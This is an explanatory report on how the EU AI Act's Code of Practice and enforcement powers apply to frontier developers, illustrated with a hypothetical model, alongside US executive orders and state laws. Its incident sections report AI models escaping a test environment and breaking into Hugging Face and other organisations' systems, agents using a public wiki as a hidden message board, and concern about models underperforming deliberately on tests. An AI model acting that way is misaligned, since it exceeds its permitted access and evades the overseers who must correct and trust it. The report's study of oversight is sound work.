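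Many of these elements resemble those in the safety frameworks that some developers had already written for themselves. The Code requires signatories to write a framework, give the AI Office the full text and review it at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. The review must cover any occasions when the company failed to follow its framework.

**Finding the risks.** While Petrel is training, Corvane runs quick automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the training compute doubles. Before release it has to carry out a full assessment. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

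- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

Corvane must consider all four named risks, even any it thinks are remote. It must also consider other possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, such as threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. But Corvane decides which of these other risks are systemic for Petrel, so the four named risks are likely to get most of the attention.

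**Testing.** For each risk, Corvane writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs evaluations and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The requirements for the tests are stricter. Testers should try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and should guard against the possibility that the model is deliberately underperforming. They should have access to a version of Petrel with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, which would delay the launch for a company that wanted to release its model the week after training ended.

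Corvane also needs outside evaluators, whom it chooses itself but who can't depend on it financially. It can go ahead without them if it searches early, such as through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also skip outside evaluation of a risk if Petrel is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

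The second exception is looser than it appears because a model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even though nobody had assessed it under the Code. The company must still know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Corvane sets its own acceptance criteria, which is the most important judgement in the process. It has to divide each of the four named risks into measurable tiers, defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that Petrel has not reached. It also has to justify the tiers and leave a safety margin. The Code does not say where the boundaries between tiers should be.

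Suppose the dangerous tier for hacking is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Corvane decides that a model reaches this tier if it succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, and halves the figure to 10 per cent as a safety margin. Petrel succeeds in 2 attempts out of 50, or 4 per cent, so Corvane judges the risk acceptable. If Corvane had started from 5 per cent instead, the limit would have been 2.5 per cent and Petrel would have exceeded it with the same test result. Corvane would then have had to add safeguards and assess the model again. Either threshold could satisfy the requirement for measurable tiers with a safety margin.

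A signatory to the Code commits to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, and reduce the risk before going on. Because the commitment covers development, a signatory has promised to stop work on a dangerous model even before release. The Act itself may not cover work before release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Omnibus kept the exclusion for pre-market research and development. It is therefore doubtful whether the Commission could punish a company for breaking this promise during training.

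**Security.** Corvane must protect Petrel's parameters from theft throughout the model's life, unless a more capable model is already free to download. Its plans must cover at least insiders and criminal groups. The Code describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. It also requires protection against "other expected threat actors", but again leaves the developer to decide whom to expect. For a frontier model, these could well include foreign governments.

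**The Model Report.** Corvane has to give the AI Office a report by the time it releases Petrel, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes all the test results relevant to the risks, including the 4 per cent success rate, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also includes any available reports by the outside evaluators. An official who thinks Corvane set its limit too high could use this evidence to challenge it.

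The report has to describe how Corvane uses Petrel to develop or supervise other models, and how it plans to improve Petrel over the next six months. Companies rarely have a commercial reason to share this information with a regulator. The report would give the AI Office some view of internal use, at least for models that also reach the market.

Corvane can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must supply an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks. The test results and description of the safeguards can arrive about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

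Corvane does not need anyone's approval to release Petrel. The Act requires no licence, and under the Code the AI Office receives documents but does not approve them. The Office could object to what it reads and use its enforcement powers, but Corvane does not have to wait for a reply before launching.

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the Act can require an independent body to assess some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, before they are sold. A company selling face-recognition software may therefore need a certificate that the developer of a frontier model does not. This is odd if the aim is to match scrutiny to the scale of possible harm. One defence is that certification requires an agreed test, and no such test exists for loss of control.

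The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

**After release**, Corvane has to keep watching for signs that its assessment was wrong. It normally has to update the Model Report every six months if Petrel is among its most capable models. It also has to update the report after a serious incident or a near miss that undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, and before releasing a deliberate change to the model that undermines those reasons. It must give enough independent researchers free access to study Petrel, and can't normally block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

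### Incident reports

When a model contributes to serious harm, the Act requires its developer to report it "without undue delay", and the Code replaces that phrase with deadlines. These run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it has good reason to suspect a connection.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
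| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose that on 1 June Corvane learns that criminals used Petrel to break into a hospital's computers, and that a patient died as a result. Corvane must report the breach by 6 June and the death by 11 June. If the attack also irreversibly disrupted the running of critical infrastructure, it must report that by 3 June. In practice, Corvane would probably write one report by the earliest deadline.

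The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, what part the model played and what Corvane is doing about it. A full analysis of the cause can come later. Corvane sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to MLex (2025).

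These deadlines are short, but they depend on the developer finding out about the incident. Corvane can look for signs of the attack in its own records if the criminals used Petrel through Corvane's website. If they downloaded a copy and ran it themselves, Corvane might learn of Petrel's involvement only from the police or the press. The deadlines also don't cover near misses, although signatories have to take these into account when they review a model's risks.

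The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is close to the kind of incident the five-day deadline covers, since the Code expressly includes cyberattacks. If a company uses the model involved only internally, whether the deadline applies would first depend on whether the Act covers such models, which is disputed.

### Who signed and what a refuser must still do

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies had signed the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The Commission does not explain the difference, though it warns that some signatures may take time to appear.

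| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta; Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

Most of the leading Western developers have therefore accepted the safety chapter. For many of the smaller signatories, signing the Code involves little of the process that Petrel went through, because the safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, which matters more than it would have a few years ago because Chinese companies now make the best models that anyone can download.

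A signatory gets a clear way to show that it complies. The Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This presumably gives them some say in how officials interpret the Code's vaguer terms. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that under the Commission's guidelines signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

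Signing the Code of Practice does not exempt a company from penalties. The recitals of the Omnibus say that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, and the Code says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would create that presumption for the duties it covered, and developers could then no longer rely on the Code for those duties.

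Meta's duties under Articles 53 and 55 are the same as if it had signed the Code. It has not committed to the Code's methods of meeting them, which include hiring outside evaluators, reporting a cyberattack within five days and sending the AI Office a Model Report when releasing a model. But it must still evaluate any model in the stricter class, reduce the model's systemic risks, protect it and report serious incidents without undue delay. Both articles require a developer outside the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, unless it follows a harmonised standard.

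xAI can use the Code to show that it meets its safety duties, but it has to find its own way of showing that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Those rules include the duty to have a copyright policy, which is the only duty under Article 53 that directly affects what a developer may use for training.

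## How the EU enforces its rules on model developers

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only ask model developers informally whether they were meeting their duties. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine its developer.

For models already on the market before August 2025, the powers begin only in August 2027, according to the trade news site PPC Land. These models include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

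### From a question to a withdrawal

Suppose an official at the AI Office reads Corvane's report on Petrel and thinks the company's 10 per cent limit for successful hacking attempts is too high.

The mildest step is an information request. Under the Act's text, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can ask for the documents that a developer has to keep, and for other information only if it is necessary to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" first, which gives the developer a chance to explain itself. In Petrel's case, the Office might ask for the records of all 50 hacking attempts and Corvane's reasons for choosing 10 per cent.

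If a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company can also be fined for giving a false or misleading answer.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. According to Christoph, it can also do so after a "qualified alert" about systemic risk from the Scientific Panel, the Act's advisory body of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible, because a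 developer that could watch the tests could train its model to pass them.

The developer also gets some protection. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. If it appoints outside experts, it must review their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep business secrets confidential. Corvane could object in writing to an expert it considered biased.

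The Commission's next step is to order changes, which Article 93 allows if the developer is breaking the rules or the model poses a serious systemic risk. The Commission could tell Corvane to repeat its tests, add safeguards, restrict Petrel in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before any order, the Commission may hold another structured dialogue, in which Corvane can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to behave differently. A developer facing withdrawal would have a strong reason to make an offer, so the first real change to a model under the Act may well come from a negotiated promise.

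The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the law. The Commission could use this power to stop Petrel's launch if it knew enough in time. But the full Model Report is due only at release, and sometimes later, so the Commission would have to rely on what it learned earlier, perhaps from the notification, Corvane's safety framework or an employee using the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

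### What a fine could cost

Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, mishandled an information request, disobeyed an order under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph describes a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but the current text sets the same ceiling for all four grounds.

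Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents on which the findings rely, with other companies' secrets removed. When setting the fine, the Commission must take account of promises the developer made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

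The €15 million limit applies to companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. If Corvane turns over €100 million, 3 per cent would be €3 million, so the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of a year's revenue. For the largest companies, the limit is 3 per cent of turnover.

For a company growing very fast, the maximum fine depends more on which year's revenue is used than on the percentage. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's securities filing. Multiplying the 2025 quarter by four gives a rough figure of $5.6 billion for that year. The quarterly growth rates in Fortune's report imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

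| Turnover used | Amount | 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | $5.6 billion | $168 million |
| First nine months of 2026 | about $33 billion | about $1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | about $2 billion |

If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the maximum fine would be about $170 million, less than one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. If the Commission waited until 2027 to decide the same case, it could threaten a much larger fine, because the maximum would be based on 2026 turnover and would exceed $1 billion. Until then, an order to leave the EU market could easily cost such a company more than the fine.

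### The first requests

Published accounts date the first information requests anywhere from late August to October 2026. The most reliable date is 24 August, which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits this date. The Commission confirmed the requests publicly on 1 September, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports, and this explains some of the later dates.

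The October dates concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In August Virkkunen said that the requests had not gone to every developer, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they went mainly to companies without such contacts, and that in mid-September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. By 12 October Virkkunen had said that requests had gone to both and to several unnamed Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the most alarm, were therefore probably not in the first round.

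More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the August requests, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports. The document had the title "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

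- how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other main subject was copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries were sketchy or missing a year after the requirement began to apply to new models. During that year, the legal requirement and the Commission's informal questions had not been enough to make these companies comply.

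In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

There is no sign that the Commission had gone beyond requesting information from model developers by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. No evaluation under Article 92 or fine had become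 public. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but no evidence links these tests to the Commission's evaluation power.

The requests may still have had an effect. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If their replies, which the public has not seen, went beyond those documents, the Act has made the companies disclose more, though only to the regulator.

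### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into part of the systems that run Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

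A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of the incidents before they became public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. For OpenAI, this presumably means before its own announcement, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident. The article is a weak source, but Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, confirms that the Commission was talking to both companies by then.

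It is less clear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in within the five days the Code sets for a serious cybersecurity breach. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

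The Alliance has the better argument about Sol. An exemption for testing before release does not fit a model that customers are already using, and the Commission treats later versions of a model as the same model. Küsters' argument is much stronger for the other model in the attack, which OpenAI had not released and which, according to OpenAI, had the broader role. But a developer must report if even one covered model contributed to the harm. On that reading, OpenAI had to report even though it was running a test at the time.

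Reporting is the easier issue, since OpenAI did notify the Commission. A fine for poor risk assessment would be harder to defend in court. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but notes that legal experts had questioned in October whether the rules cover such research. OpenAI could argue that the failure concerned an unreleased research model and that the break-in happened in July, before the Commission had any power to fine. The Commission would do better to focus on Sol and on any weakness in OpenAI's precautions that continued after 2 August.

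A later incident may be a better test of whether developers report promptly. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

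The Commission's statements became firmer over these weeks. In July its officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was a public threat to use the strongest power in the Act, which the Commission had still not used almost three months later.

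### Whether the AI Office is too slow

Critics began complaining before the powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance describing Europe's response to the break-in as "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. In November, several civil-society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with every further step the Act allows.

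The usual argument is that supervision starts with requests for information. The AI Act supports this, because the Commission ordinarily evaluates a model after finding the developer's information insufficient. Skipping these requests would give the developer an easy ground for appeal.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began imposing its main duties on the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as fast under the AI Act as it did under the Digital Services Act.

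That is a good defence of the absence of fines, but a weaker one of the delay in questioning OpenAI. The Commission knew of the break-in by the end of July and could demand documents from 2 August. It appears to have relied on informal talks until about October, when it decided that the company had not volunteered enough information. Frontier models also change faster than platforms do. ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra by September, so any order about the models in the July incident could arrive after OpenAI had moved its customers to a successor.

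The caution is partly due to the small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The evaluation unit and the AI safety team may well be the same team. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

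The safety team has roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies being questioned. That may be enough to read the companies' replies, but it is very few people to repeat a frontier developer's tests. The AI Office also has other work, including enforcing the rules on chatbots that model developers themselves sell. It can hire independent experts, but Christoph considers qualified evaluators even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

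This shortage matters because much of the system relies on developers' reports about themselves. The Digital SME Alliance complains that almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident comes from the company responsible for it. The November letter makes the same point about the Act's most demanding duties and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. Evaluations could solve this problem in a way that more questionnaires would not, but they are also the power that requires the most skilled people.

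The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers with the strictest duties under the AI Act are American, so a large fine under that law would add to this dispute. There is no direct evidence that this pressure has slowed the AI Office. The Commission has shown that it will penalise an American company, but it announced the Google fine before Trump's warning, and the first AI Act fine would come after it.

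The Commission has one formal investigation that involves a frontier developer's AI, the January 2026 case over xAI's Grok. That case concerns X's duties as a large platform under the Digital Services Act, so the Commission could have opened it without the AI Act. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6 per cent of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model developers. If X changes how Grok handles images because of the case, that change would be an effect of the Digital Services Act.

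## The US executive orders of 2023 to 2025: a reporting duty made and withdrawn

The US government could require frontier developers to answer questions two and a half years before the European Commission could. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and by January 2024 the Commerce Department was asking companies about their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration then targeted states that had passed their own AI laws.

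### What developers had to report

Most of the order gave work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general models that were good, or could easily become good, at seriously dangerous tasks such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. In practice, the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations determined which models were covered.

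Under the text in the Federal Register, a company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its dangers, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

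NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events. But the order did not require those tests, so a developer that had not run them had no results to report. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the developer to evaluate the model.

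Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one, even if they had no plans to train anything. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days, to train a model at the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs achieve well below the theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it, training would take about a month. The government would therefore have known about any cluster in the country that could train a reportable model that quickly.

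Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers from them to train large models. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The first reports and the unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Some companies completed it, according to BIS's proposed rule of that September (Federal Register, 2024). The public has not seen their answers, because the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

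The proposed rule would have replaced this single survey with quarterly reporting. If Corvane had planned to start training Petrel on 1 August 2025, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have had to email BIS a notice by 15 April covering everything it planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and Corvane would have had 30 days to answer them and seven more for any follow-up. After Petrel, it would have had to keep filing for seven quarters, if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

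The quarterly deadlines allowed a developer to start a training run before reporting it. If Corvane had decided in late April to start training in June, its first notice would not have been due until 15 July. Most developers plan such large runs further ahead, but a company that already owned the chips could have moved that fast.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty mainly covered models that companies had yet to build. BIS put the total work at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

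The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, expected a final rule within months and warned that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for not complying. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, though its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously. The Commerce Department never finalised the rule, so no quarterly reports fell due.

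Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release. Companies didn't need approval or have to wait for BIS to reply. If Corvane had reported that Petrel could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could still have released Petrel the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a stronger power in the Defense Production Act, to make companies put federal contracts first, but the order didn't use it. Even that power is much weaker than a power to forbid a company to sell a product.

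### A light duty or an overreach

The case for the order is that it required little of developers and gave the government information it needed. Officials can't prepare for a dangerous model if they first hear of it on launch day. The Defense Production Act also expressly allows the government to collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence, and BIS already surveyed other industries under that power. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether the underlying models were reliable and safe from sabotage.

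Critics thought this stretched an emergency statute too far. The Mercatus Center also argued that the Act's definition of national defence is too narrow to support parts of the order. The Trump administration objected more to where the order might lead. Its July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), said the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The survey looks legally sound, since it is close to what BIS does with other industries. The safety tests are harder to fit into the Act, because whether a chatbot can teach someone to make a virus has little to do with whether American factories can supply the army. BIS answered that the government might have to invest in defences against people who misuse these models. That is true, but the same argument would let the government question almost any technology company about almost any danger. This is the critics'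 best point, and it concerns what a later president could demand. It is a weak complaint about the burden on developers in 2024, which was a few hundred hours of paperwork. No court ruled on the legal question.

The order constrained developers by requiring disclosure, though perhaps only slightly. Several leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to share information about AI risks with governments, so Commerce might have got some of the answers anyway. There is no evidence that the reports changed how any company trained a model or when it released one.

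### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders. Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, told officials to review what agencies had done under Order 14110, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan. People sometimes wrongly credit it with the revocation.

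The reporting duty ended immediately, which left the proposed rule with nothing to carry out. BIS kept its authority to run such surveys, because Trump left in place the 2012 order that granted it, Executive Order 13603, and the Defense Production Act was still in force in August 2026. The Commerce Department could therefore have sent developers another survey under Trump, but there is no sign that it did.

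The government kept its testing body but renamed it CAISI and changed its priorities. Under the action plan, CAISI was to help assess frontier models for national security risks and study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan also kept the council of chief AI officers, which coordinates federal agencies' own use of AI. NIST's guide to managing AI risks stayed too, but NIST was to delete its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's order. They do not include compulsory reports from developers. Government staff could still test models, but they now needed the developer's consent.

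### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

States passed 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to a tracking firm cited by S&P Global. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to counter these laws in several ways.

A 2025 executive order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's free speech protections (Federal Register, 2025). The second category matters more to frontier developers because the main state laws on frontier models are disclosure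 laws.

States with laws on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband funding that isn't for building networks, called "non-deployment" funding (ISE Magazine, *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*). Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state could meet those conditions by not passing such a law, or by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

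The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws on AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

The order is weak mainly because a president can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and an agency sometimes can, within the powers Congress has given it. Congress had already refused to override state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them. The task force therefore has to challenge the laws one at a time and persuade judges that each is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

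One of its arguments is that a state interferes with interstate commerce when it regulates AI companies across the country. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of a similar argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. An argument based on the First Amendment is more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report on how they handle categories of content such as hate speech. But a frontier developer's test results are more factual than opinions about hate speech, and courts generally give governments more room to require factual disclosures.

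The funding conditions are also open to legal challenge. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the grant. Broadband has little connection to a law about catastrophic AI risk, and states could argue that Congress never attached this condition to the money.

### California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state laws apply specifically to frontier developers. In *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts named both as possible targets of the Commerce list. S&P Global reports that two members of Congress urged Commerce to add one of the two, the RAISE Act, arguing that it makes New York a "de facto national regulator".

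| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional |
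| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws make large developers publish a safety framework. California's also makes them publish a report with each new model, summarising how they assessed catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also requires them to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

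CSIS found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both laws before the final text. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators, but they must disclose whether they did. Neither law requires anyone's approval before a release.

Under California's S.B. 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. The state's attorney general can now enforce promises that a company could once drop quietly. But the company writes the framework, so it can avoid violations by promising less. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

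Most of this does not apply to a small developer. California would require Corvane, with revenue of around €100 million, to publish basic information about Petrel and report serious incidents, but Corvane would not need a framework and the state couldn't fine it under S.B. 53.

### What the December order achieved

The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. The other agencies missed their deadlines. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), found that by 22 June the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its notice on broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission couldn't start its work until Commerce published the list.

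The administration's clearest success came in Colorado. The state's law on "algorithmic discrimination" was the only one the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It concerned AI used for decisions such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring, not catastrophic risks from frontier models. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but permitted discrimination meant to promote diversity.

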